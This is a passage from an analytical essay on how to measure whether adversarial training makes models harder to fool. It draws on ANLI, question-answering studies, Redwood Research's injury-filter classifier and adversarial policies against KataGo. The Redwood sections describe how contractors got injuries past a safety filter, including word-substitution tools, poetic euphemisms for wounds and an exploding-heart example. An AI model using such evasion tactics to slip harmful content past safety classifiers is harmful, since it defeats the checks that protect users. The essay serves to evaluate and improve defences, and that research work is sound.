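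As with the Facebook classifier, this selection inflates the gain from the next patch, and ANLI's scores give a rough estimate of how much. The table shows the gain on each round's test set from adding that round's training examples, for the model the writers had attacked and for one they hadn't.

| Round | Attacked model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT: 0.0 to 44.2 (+44.2) | RoBERTa: 54.0 to 68.7 (+14.7) |
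| 2 | RoBERTa: 19.3 to 44.3 (+25.0) | BERT: 32.6 to 45.2 (+12.6) |
| 3 | RoBERTa: 20.4 to 44.4 (+24.0) | BERT: 33.4 to 46.1 (+12.7) |

In every round the attacked model appears to gain about two or three times as much as the other model. The larger gain shifts from BERT to RoBERTa when the target does, so the difference isn't simply that one model learns better from such examples. A developer who attacks a model, retrains it and tests it on the remaining attacks will get a number like those in the middle column. The right-hand column is probably closer to what the training examples contributed.

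A fresh copy of the attacked model has the same problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained a range of models on standard NLI data and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance, but RoBERTa scored clearly below it, even though this copy had never been trained on ANLI or attacked by a writer. In a larger experiment, they used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy examples from ordinary test sets, then ranked newly trained models on the remaining examples. Nearly all fell several places on the set filtered by their own type, and none rose.

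Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating many models and not using the attacked model to measure how difficult a test is. Kiela and colleagues targeted two models with different architectures in a fourth round of NLI attacks on Dynabench, partly so that the examples would depend less on the weaknesses of either. But a company that wants to know whether its own patch worked can't test someone else's model instead. It needs attacks chosen without reference to either the patched or the unpatched version, or attackers who target both.

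### What each error cost to find

Nie and colleagues also measured how hard the writers had to work by counting the attempts for each context until the writer succeeded or ran out of attempts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that were verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
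| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

The average time to find an error rose by 78% from round 1 to round 2, but training on the round 1 examples was only one of several changes. The researchers also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, added another standard dataset to the training data, used several copies of the model instead of one, raised the workers' pay and doubled the number of tries allowed. RoBERTa would probably have been harder to fool than BERT even without the round 1 examples.

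Raising the cap on tries can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't changed. Suppose that in half of the contexts every try has a 50% chance of fooling the model, and in the other half no try ever works. With a cap of 5, writers make an average of 3.5 tries per context, and 14% of their tries succeed. With a cap of 10, they make an average of 6.0 tries, and 8% succeed. The success rate falls because writers make twice as many tries in the contexts where no try works.

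Those invented figures are close to the published means, so the medians are better evidence. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 only affects contexts in which the writer has already failed five times, so it can't shift a median of 2 unless writers also change how they work. Since the median doubled to 4, the model in round 2 was almost certainly harder to fool, but this doesn't show how much of the difference came from the patch and how much from the switch to RoBERTa.

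Round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3 make a cleaner comparison. Both used the same type of model, source of texts and cap on tries, and the main difference was that the newer RoBERTa had also trained on round 2. The share of hypotheses that were verified errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the median number of tries rose from 4 to 5. But the median time per error stayed at about 190 seconds, and the mean fell slightly. So training on round 2 seems to have made each try somewhat less likely to succeed without making errors slower to find. Practice or higher pay may have made the writers faster, which would hide some of the improvement. Redwood Research later reduced this kind of uncertainty by timing attackers who didn't know which version they faced.

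### Where current models stand

ANLI is no longer nearly impossible, but recent models' scores on it still vary widely. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, though not the strongest available. On 400 sampled items from each of the three rounds, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9%, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning turned off, averaged 57.7%, barely above the 56.1% of Nie and colleagues' own RoBERTa. Smaller models do worse on round 3. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models and found F1 scores of 45.5 to 61.5 without worked examples in the prompt, and 66.8 at best with them.

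Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the progress. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public corpus used to train an earlier version of OLMo, an open model, and found text from over 70% of the contexts in rounds 1 and 2. But they found few of the longer hypotheses, and items whose contexts they found were no more robust to deleted or shuffled words than other items.

The newer models can also be used to check whether the attacks became harder, since ANLI's writers never attacked them. OLMo 3 32B scored about 74% on round 1, 61% on round 2 and 57% on round 3. The contexts in rounds 1 and 2 came from the same source, so the 13-point drop between them suggests that the writers produced harder examples when they faced a better model.

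## Twenty rounds judged by an independent test set

Most of the test sets described so far came from people trying to fool some version of a model. A retrained model might do better on them only because it has learned to handle the kind of example such people write. To rule this out, researchers need test examples that people wrote without targeting any model. Two studies from 2021 used such examples, and their results seem at first to disagree.

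### One round, with randomly assigned workers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers in it. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay, and the first two earned 15 cents extra for each question the model got wrong.

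The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into one set, two random questions from the same group went into a second, and two from the no-model group went into a third. With the second set, they could separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

The part of the experiment most like patching a model added each set to the 23,100 questions from the original model's training data. The table shows how often RoBERTa, which none of these workers had attacked, gave exactly the right answer.

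| Test questions | Original training data | With questions that fooled BERT | With random attempts to fool BERT | With ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool BERT | 26.5% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 26.6% |
| Written to fool BiDAF, an older model | 37.9% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| DROP | 37.2% | 43.3% | 46.5% | 40.2% |
| SQuAD | 61.9% | 58.2% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| NewsQA | 38.6% | 33.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
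| TriviaQA | 47.5% | 38.8% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| SearchQA | 39.7% | 28.2% | 30.6% | 36.0% |

The first two test sets came from earlier adversarial work. The other five are among 12 existing datasets used as an outside check, and one of the five, DROP, is also adversarial. Adding the found errors improved RoBERTa by 9 to 12 points on the first two sets but lowered its score on 10 of the 12 outside datasets, so a developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have judged the fix a success.

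BERT's results were less alarming. Its scores started much lower, and adding the questions that had fooled it raised them on 10 of the 12 datasets, though adding ordinary questions raised them more on 11. When the researchers trained BERT on only one kind of question, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12, often by more than 10 points.

Randomly chosen attempts to fool BERT mostly made better training data than successful ones, probably because the successes leave out whatever BERT was already good at. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT's skill with dates and stopped asking about them. Kiela and colleagues had recommended mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones in training, and testing on both. But RoBERTa's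 scores fell even with a mix that contained twice as many original questions as found errors.

### Twenty rounds, with two comparison groups

Wallace and colleagues (2021) argued in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that one to three rounds are too few to judge the method. Each round may expose only some kinds of error, so the benefit should grow as later rounds cover more of the task.

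They went back to natural-language inference and had three groups of workers write examples about the same ten passages. Each group wrote 550 examples a round for 20 rounds. The first group had no model, the second tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained every round on the group's own examples. Each group's total of 11,000 examples was close to the size of Kaushik and colleagues' training sets, so the amount of data can't explain why the two studies had different results. But Kaushik and colleagues' questions covered about 3,400 passages, not ten.

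The researchers compared the three sets of training data using about 1,000 test examples that experts had written about the same passages without interacting with a model. Nobody kept or discarded examples based on how any version of the model answered them, so the set avoids the target-model selection that distorted ANLI's scores.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the best model. Stopping after three rounds, as ANLI did, would have made attacking the model look like a waste of effort. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's examples was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the ordinary model was right about 79% of the time. People scored 93.2%. If the 6.8% they got wrong were mostly ambiguous or mislabeled examples that no model could reliably get right, the reduction in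 fixable errors was larger, at about 38%.

Wallace and colleagues checked the differences with McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If $b$ of these favor one model and $c$ favor the other, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 6.63 is significant at the 1% level. The two accuracies are enough to show that the main result passes. On 1,000 examples, the models make about 156 and 211 errors, so $b-c$ is about 55. The sum $b+c$ is largest if the models never fail on the same example, in which case it is 367 and the statistic is about 8.2. Any overlap between their errors makes it larger.

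This test treats the two trained models as fixed, though, and each condition had only one group of workers. If the third group included a few unusually inventive people, they could account for part of the advantage, and more test examples wouldn't reveal that.

The advantage doesn't seem to depend on the type of model workers attacked, since the third group's examples also helped ALBERT, a different type. Wallace and colleagues also found that these examples were more varied in wording and grammar than ordinary examples, and had fewer cues that let a model guess the label without reading the passage. This fits their argument that later rounds cover more of the task.

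### What the fixed-model group controls for

In the third group, the share of examples that fooled the model fell over the 20 rounds. On its own, this would be as hard to interpret as the falling rates in the offensive-language studies, because the model may have improved, but the workers may also have tired, run out of ideas or been replaced by less able ones.

The second group's model never changed, so any change in its fooling rate must have come from the workers. That rate stayed roughly steady, but it should have fallen if workers in general had been getting worse at the task. The fall in the third group's rate therefore probably came from the retraining. A lasting difference in skill between the groups can't explain the fall, because it would affect the level of each rate and not its trend.

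The formula used for the hate-speech study has a term for how much the attackers improved against the old model, and a group that attacks an unchanged model estimates that term directly. Here the estimate was close to zero, so the fall in the third group's rate is a fair estimate of how much harder the model became for these workers to fool.

The control isn't perfect, because the two groups had different experiences. A worker facing the fixed model could find a trick in round 2 and still be using it in round 20, while retraining repeatedly made the third group's tricks stop working. The second group's rate might therefore have stayed steady because growing practice offset growing fatigue. Workers who keep failing may also become more discouraged than workers who keep succeeding. Having some members of the two groups swap models in the last few rounds would have tested for both problems.

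This is still little extra work for a developer who plans to patch a system repeatedly, who only has to keep the original version running and assign some of the attackers to it throughout. It can't show whether the patches fixed errors that neither group would have looked for, so the expert test set was also necessary.

### Ten passages, and what experts think of

The main weakness of the study is that the training and test examples were about the same ten passages. Each group wrote about 1,100 examples per passage, so a model could learn a lot about them. The third group's examples brought no improvement on MNLI or on HANS, which tests whether models infer entailment merely because two sentences share words. The 26% reduction therefore applies to new statements about familiar passages, and there is little reason to expect the same on unfamiliar ones. The study used so few passages because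 covering thousands this densely would have taken millions of examples.

The test set was also not fully independent. The researchers wrote 680 of the examples themselves, knowing what the study was comparing. They couldn't tailor examples to a particular model's answers, but experts trying to write a good test of inference will probably think of the same well-known difficulties, such as negation and arithmetic, as workers trying to fool a model. If so, the test somewhat favors the adversarial training data. One way to check would be to compare the scores on these 680 examples with those on the 320 written by other experts.

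A set like this provides very little evidence about rare errors. Suppose a kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 ordinary uses. A random sample of 1,000 uses would miss it about 90% of the time, and an expert test set will contain it only if one of the experts thinks of it. If one does, it might make up 1% of the test, a hundred times its share in ordinary use. So the 15.6% error rate on the expert set is not an estimate of how often the model would fail in practice. The set is useful for comparing models, but only on the kinds of difficulty the experts had in mind.

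### Whether the benefit holds elsewhere

Other work gives some support to the idea that training on found errors can improve results on independent tests. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), people used a tool called AdaVision to find topics on which an image classifier failed, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those failures. Accuracy on new images from the same topics rose by 18.6 points. In test sets from other sources, accuracy on a group of image classes rose from 78% to 84%, without losses elsewhere. This took one round, so whether many rounds are needed may depend on the task or on how people collect the errors.

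Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, tested ANLI's three rounds in a similar way. They replaced part of MNLI's training data with ANLI's examples, keeping the total the same, and tested RoBERTa on datasets from other sources. They did the same with their own dataset, WANLI, which was built without anyone trying to fool a model. They picked out examples for which a model's confidence in the right answer had varied widely during training, had GPT-3 imitate them, and had crowdworkers label and sometimes revise the results.

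| Test set | MNLI only | Part replaced by ANLI | Part replaced by WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, compiled by hand | 68.5% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| HANS | 78.1% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| QNLI, from question answering | 52.7% | 68.7% | 77.0% |
| BIG-Bench | 64.7% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

ANLI's examples helped on three of these four sets, but not on the hand-compiled one, which is the most like Wallace and colleagues' expert test. WANLI's examples helped more on all four, with about 60,000 fewer new examples. So adversarial examples may be useful largely because they are difficult and varied, and such examples can also be produced without attackers.

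A patch can also have a side effect that accuracy doesn't measure. A study in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), edited by Bartolo, Kirk and colleagues, found no clear difference in accuracy between inference models trained on ordinary and on adversarial examples. But the model trained only on adversarial examples was considerably more overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the problem. If a patch raises a model's confidence in its remaining errors, those errors become harder to find by checking low-confidence outputs, even if the patch adds no new ones.

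Theory also gives reason to doubt that more rounds will keep helping. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyze an idealized process in which annotators find every error of the current model. The developer mixes those errors with the original data and all earlier errors, then trains a new model that may still be wrong on a small share $\epsilon$ of the mix. If the original data is close enough to the inputs that matter, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate on the order of $\epsilon^2$. Further rounds are not guaranteed to help, and Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the vote's error rate never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$, however many rounds follow.

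The obstacle is that models can forget earlier patches. Suppose the allowed error rate $\epsilon$ is 5%. After 20 rounds, an equal mix of the original data and the 20 batches of errors has 21 parts, each about 4.8% of the total. A new model could get an entire early batch wrong and still stay within the 5% limit. Mislabeled examples make this worse, because models keep getting them "wrong" and they come to dominate the training data.

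These are worst cases, but when the researchers simulated the process with a set of small photographs and a standard inference dataset, the error rate also leveled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. The simulations only changed the weights of examples in a fixed dataset, so no round could introduce a new kind of example. Wallace and colleagues' workers could keep inventing new kinds, which may be why their later rounds still helped. A developer can guard against forgetting with a replay test that runs each new version on the attacks from every earlier round.

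## Redwood Research's injury classifier: minutes per new failure

Nie and colleagues timed the writers who attacked their models, but the writers' pay, the rules and the models changed between rounds. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, ran a timing experiment that avoided most of these problems. The same people attacked old and new versions of a classifier over the same two weeks, without knowing which version they faced.

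### A filter for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one language model reads three sentences of a story, mostly fan fiction, and writes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, as do illness and death.

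The injuries stood in for catastrophes, outputs that a system should never produce on any input, so the researchers set the threshold very low, at a score of about 0.2%. At that threshold, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

### Three kinds of attack

The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story snippets. In the first of three attacks on it, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and people labeled the paraphrases that got past the classifier.

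For the third attack, contractors rewrote a violent snippet using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. In one published example, an attacker spent 23 minutes on substitutions and manual edits to bring the score of a snippet about searching through a hundred bodies down from 67% to 0.2%.

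After each kind of attack, the researchers added the new examples to the earlier ones and trained another classifier. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets so that every classifier had the same amount of training data.

| Classifier | Examples added | Share of them with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none (166,210 ordinary snippets) | 10% |
| Manual | 1,492 handwritten | 46% |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 paraphrased | 21% |
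| Final | 4,904 rewritten with the tool | 62% |

### How the researchers timed the attackers

To compare the four classifiers, the researchers had contractors attack them with the rewriting tool over 14 days. Each contractor faced the classifiers in a random order, changed classifier every day, and spent at least three days on each. The contractors clocked in and out, and the website clocked them out after five minutes without activity. Two other contractors checked whether each successful rewrite contained an injury, and a third settled disagreements. The time per failure is the total time spent on a classifier divided by the number of confirmed successful rewrites.

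Attackers get better with practice, which may have hidden some of the effect of the patches in ANLI. The random order prevents that here. But contractors changed classifiers only once a day, so they still had time to learn tricks that worked on a particular one.

Contractors who knew they faced the hardened version might have given up sooner or tried harder. The four classifiers had slightly different thresholds, which could have revealed which one a contractor faced, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make every threshold look like 5%. A contractor could still have guessed, but only from how difficult the task was.

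The researchers also gave each classifier about the same amount of time instead of collecting the same number of failures from each, because this choice affects the average time per failure. Suppose two contractors both need 10 minutes per failure against an old classifier. Against the new one, the first still needs 10 minutes and the second needs 90. If each must find 50 failures, they take 5,000 minutes to find 100, an average of 50 minutes per failure. If each instead works for 15 hours, the first finds 90 failures and the second finds 10, an average of 18 minutes per failure.

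With quotas, the second contractor accounts for half of the time spent on the old classifier but 90% on the new one, so the two averages describe different mixes of people. With equal time, each contractor supplies half of the hours for both classifiers. The result also gives the number of failures that this group would find in a given number of working hours.

### Who the testers were

Random assignment doesn't help if all the attackers share the same habits, so it matters whether the testers had also produced the attacks used in training. Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether they had, and their appendix refers to the testers only as "our contractors". It describes a method similar to the one that had produced the training examples.

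Surge AI, a data-labeling company, supplied attackers for the project. It picked people with creative-writing backgrounds, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience, and trained them on Redwood's instructions. It expected the next phase, against the updated model, to be much harder because "our old strategies will likely fail". This is some further evidence that one team continued from training to testing, but it isn't proof, and Redwood also hired contractors through other channels.

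It is safest to assume that many of the testers had helped make the patches. They were not a fresh red team, and there is no evidence that Redwood reserved any of them as held-out attackers. But the test rewrites were new and started from snippets the researchers had kept out of training, so this was more than a replay test.

### Twice as long per failure

The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second row comes from a smaller experiment in which contractors worked without the tool.

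| | Baseline | Final | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) | 2.0 |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) | 2.2 (1.5–3.5) |

The patches roughly doubled the effort attackers needed to find a new failure. The final classifier flagged 24.5% of harmless ordinary snippets, slightly fewer than the baseline's 25.5%, so the gain didn't come from flagging more of everything. Flagging more overall may explain part of the improvement in the Facebook study.

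The final classifier had trained on both handwritten and tool-assisted attacks, so neither row tests it against an unfamiliar method. The two intermediate classifiers had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites, but contractors using the tool still took longer to fool each successive classifier. Some of the benefit therefore carried over from one method of attack to another, at least when similar people used both.

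The doubling shows beyond reasonable doubt that the patches had some effect on these attackers. But contractors still needed only 26 minutes per new failure, and a system that must never fail would need many such doublings. There is no particular reason to expect the second doubling to be as easy as the first.

### What the random test could detect

Ziegler and colleagues also ran all four classifiers on 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline, paraphrase and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the manual classifier missed three.

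This test could hardly have detected an improvement. Suppose a patch fixed half of the baseline's errors and created no new ones. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact version of the test that Wallace and colleagues used, the new classifier would need to catch at least six injuries that the old one missed. The baseline missed only two injuries in 100,000 snippets, so the patch would fix about one per 100,000, and the researchers would have needed about 600,000 snippets to expect six. Even then, the chance of a significant result would be only a little over 50%. They had at least two people label every snippet, so a test that large would have been expensive.

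The number of missed injuries also isn't quite the failure rate that a user would experience. The system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one, so a violent prompt gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. For a given prompt, let $a$ be the share of sentences that the classifier accepts, and $m$ the share that it accepts even though they contain an injury. The share of the system's outputs that contain an injury is then

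$$\frac{m}{a}.$$

If the classifier accepts 5% of the sentences for a violent prompt, and 0.1% of all the sentences describe injuries but are wrongly accepted, then 2% of the outputs are failures. If it accepts 90% of the sentences for a calm prompt, and the same 0.1% are wrongly accepted injuries, then about 0.1% of the outputs are failures.

After adjusting for this, Ziegler and colleagues estimate 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier. The 95% intervals are 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, so these estimates don't clearly distinguish the two classifiers either. The researchers warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a few missed injuries on very violent prompts would raise the rate substantially.

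When failures are this rare, attack effort is much easier to measure than the failure rate. At 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs, a person who needed 10 seconds to read each output would spend over 90 hours finding one failure of the baseline system, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with the tool. But the attackers' times are weak evidence of how often ordinary prompts produce injuries, and a patch could double one without changing the other.

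### Surviving errors and new ones

An attacker who fools a patched model may have found an old error that the patch missed or a new one that the patch created. A developer needs to do more of the same work to fix old errors, but new errors suggest that each patch partly undoes the one before it.

Ziegler and colleagues separated the two by running the rewrites aimed at each classifier on the other three. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites aimed at its predecessors. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the errors contractors found in it had been there from the start. The baseline evidently had many more errors than the contractors had found while attacking it.

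Target-model selection affects this comparison too, because each rewrite had to fool the classifier it was aimed at. But if the classifiers had been equally robust, selection would have distorted the results similarly in both directions. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain why attacks on the final classifier fooled the baseline far more often than attacks on the baseline fooled the final classifier.

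The result covers only the kinds of error that these contractors looked for. If they had developed their tactics against earlier versions, they would find surviving errors, where those tactics still worked. New errors might lie among inputs that the baseline handled well, which experienced attackers had learned not to try. The direct threats in the German hate-speech study were inputs of this kind.

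The random snippets provide a small check that doesn't depend on the attackers. The final classifier missed two injuries, one of which the baseline had caught, and it caught one that the baseline had missed. These are too few cases to show whether new errors are common, but the final classifier's errors were not just a subset of the baseline's.

### How serious the failures were

A count of failures doesn't measure how serious they are, so one of the researchers took ten successful rewrites for each classifier and rated their severity from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The score combined how bad the injury was with how clearly the text implied it. Later classifiers' failures tended to be milder.

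In the worst of the ten snippets against the baseline, a character mentions that another has only one hand left. In the worst of the ten against the final classifier, a woman who has jumped to her death meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. Her own death is in the prompt, so it doesn't count as a new injury. One person's ratings of forty snippets are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the researchers' general impression that contractors produced mostly borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers.

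The labels contributed to this. Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company, the people who checked the test snippets could answer only "Yes" or "No", so many doubtful cases were labeled as injuries. Labelers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of the random ones.

If later failures were milder, the doubling in time understates how much harder it became for these contractors to find a serious one. Suppose half of the baseline's failures were serious but only a quarter of the final classifier's were. The time per serious failure would then quadruple, from 26 to 104 minutes. Redwood didn't publish the figures needed to calculate the actual increase, and contractors looking for serious failures might have worked differently anyway.

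Ziegler and colleagues report that a member of the research team looked for serious failures and, after about an hour with the tool, got an unambiguous death past the classifier. In the passage, a character suggests using camouflaged ships and disguised pilots, then his heart explodes and he dies instantly. The team later reported a close variant that took about 40 minutes to find. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

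These times aren't comparable with the contractors' 26 minutes, because the researcher was looking for a different kind of failure. Nobody timed the same search against the baseline, so we can't tell whether the patches made these failures harder to find. The examples show that blatant errors remained after three kinds of adversarial training, and that the mild failures the contractors found were a poor guide to the worst ones left.

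The contractors were following the researchers' instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet an injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely recognizable. Paying them more for worse injuries would have directed them away from such cases, just as the bonus in Beat the Machine directed workers toward confident errors.

### A classifier that recognizes its attackers

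The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive in tone. It had hoped to build a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it had fallen well short. It didn't think the project proved that the approach fails, since different training choices might have worked better. Ziegler had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

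The team also came to suspect that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing its attackers' style. A classifier may learn to give a higher risk score to any text that looks like a contractor's rewrite, without getting better at recognizing injuries.

Training would have rewarded the classifier for raising its score on oddly worded text, because 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites contained injuries, compared with only 10% of the ordinary snippets. The rewrites are oddly worded because the tool encourages people to replace one word after another with whatever lowers the score most. The published example includes phrases such as "That Lone Wanderer". Raising the score on such text would also have made the classifier harder for the same contractors to fool, since they kept producing it.

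The contractors' tactics were repetitive too. Surge AI describes one tactic of saying that something had to happen to prevent an injury, then that it didn't happen, and another of describing wounds poetically, with "wine-colored wetness" instead of blood. Once the team found a tactic that worked, it would "double down" on it and try variations. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler said the contractors had relied on a handful of similar strategies and that others almost certainly existed.

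A follow-up analysis by the team is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labeled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. Its injury scores for these rewrites were still very low, so the improvement must have come from scores rising just enough to cross a threshold of about 0.2%. That could have happened because the classifier scored odd wording slightly higher in general, or because it got slightly better at recognizing injuries. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and the team thought it was too small to learn much from so few adversarial examples.

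The checkers found no injury in 16% of the rewrites submitted during the timing experiment, and these harmless rewrites could help to tell these explanations apart. One could measure how often the final classifier rejects the ones written against the baseline. If it rejects them about as often as the rewrites that do contain injuries, it is probably reacting to the style. Redwood released its adversarial datasets and classifiers, so outsiders could run this check.

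### What a fresh red team would have added

A fresh red team could have attacked the baseline and final classifiers alongside the regular contractors, with the same random assignment and blinding, to test whether the patches also worked against attackers with different habits. As in the hate-speech study, the test would be whether the newcomers' time per failure also doubled between the two versions, regardless of their skill.

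Such a test would not have taken very much time. If newcomers needed an average of an hour per failure against the baseline and their successes came at random, about 50 hours of attacks on each version would give a four-in-five chance of telling a doubling of that time from no change. The test would need more people and more hours if a few talented people found most of the failures.

Newcomers would also spend some of that time on tactics that never worked. Surge AI's team began with euphemisms and double negatives, and the classifier caught them all. The researchers could have let the newcomers practise on an unrelated classifier first, which would have taught them the task without passing on the old team's methods.

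A new team using the same tool would not have been a sufficient test. The tool's suggestions come from one language model and favor whatever lowers the classifier's score, so the new team's text would have some of the same oddities, and a classifier that had learned to recognize them would still do well. Some of the newcomers should therefore work without the tool. The regular contractors' ratio of 2.2 without the tool is mildly reassuring, because it means the improvement wasn't only a reaction to the tool's word choices. But this reassurance is limited, because the final classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks and thousands of paraphrases of them.

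The researcher who found the exploding heart came closest to being a fresh attacker, with different tactics and a different goal. If that researcher had spent a few days attacking both the baseline and the final classifier without knowing which was which, the experiment would have produced a second ratio, comparing how long this attacker took to find each severe failure in the two classifiers. That ratio would have been more useful than the published one for a system meant to prevent catastrophes.

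The team drew other lessons. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks, and thought frequent updates would have forced contractors to abandon tactics that had stopped working. Examples that only looked like attacks would also have stopped getting through, so contractors would have had to write more natural text. This would probably have produced a better patch, but outside attackers would still have needed to test it.

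### After the experiment

Redwood's next step was to work on simpler tasks in which a program can check whether an output is a failure. Ziegler said in the interview that this would let the team compare kinds of attack and training much faster. He also regretted defining injury so broadly. He would have preferred to count only clear cases as failures in testing while training the classifier to reject a wider range, so that borderline sentences served as a safety margin.

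With automatic checking, researchers can run far more attacks and don't have to argue about borderline cases. But if programs also do the attacking, minutes of human work are no longer a natural measure of effort, and researchers have to count queries or computing power instead. The UK AI Security Institute later went back to measuring human time, recording how long experts took to break the safeguards of commercial models.

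## Go programs attacked again after retraining

A series of experiments on the board game Go has measured attack effort in computing power. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The rules determine who won, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded. (OpenAI has since trained attackers for language models, where success is harder to judge.) Researchers can also train an attacker from scratch, so that it carries over no strategies from earlier ones.

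### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations before it moves. Search is measured in *visits*, each roughly one position examined. At one visit per move the program doesn't look ahead, and at 64 visits its recent versions are already superhuman.

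KataGo learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an attacker, a new network with random initial settings, by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. It trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

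The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took only the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

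The researchers trained a second attacker from scratch against a patched version of KataGo, using 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The new attacker won 95.7% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It uses what the researchers call the cyclic attack, in which it lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it.

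The second attacker also won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the passing rule, so the patch hadn't created this weakness. Retesting with only the first attacker would have made the fix look perfect.

### Retraining KataGo on the cyclic attack

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, selected positions from the cyclic attacker's games, and KataGo began about 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, the original cyclic attacker was winning 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

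They also ran this updated attacker on the old KataGo. The figures below are for 4,096 visits, except the figure of zero, which is for 1,600.

| | KataGo before retraining | KataGo after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic attacker | 97% | 0% |
| Updated cyclic attacker | 56% | 47% |

The retraining appears to have solved the problem when tested against the original attacker, but it lowered the updated attacker's win rate by only 9 points. Neither row is a fair test, because each attacker had practised on one of the two versions, which distorts the comparison in much the same way as target-model selection. It seems better to compare the win rates of each version's own attacker, which were 97% before retraining and 47% after, and to note that the second attacker used about 50% more computing power. The retraining did make KataGo harder to beat, but by much less than the replay test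 suggests.

### Three defences and seven attackers

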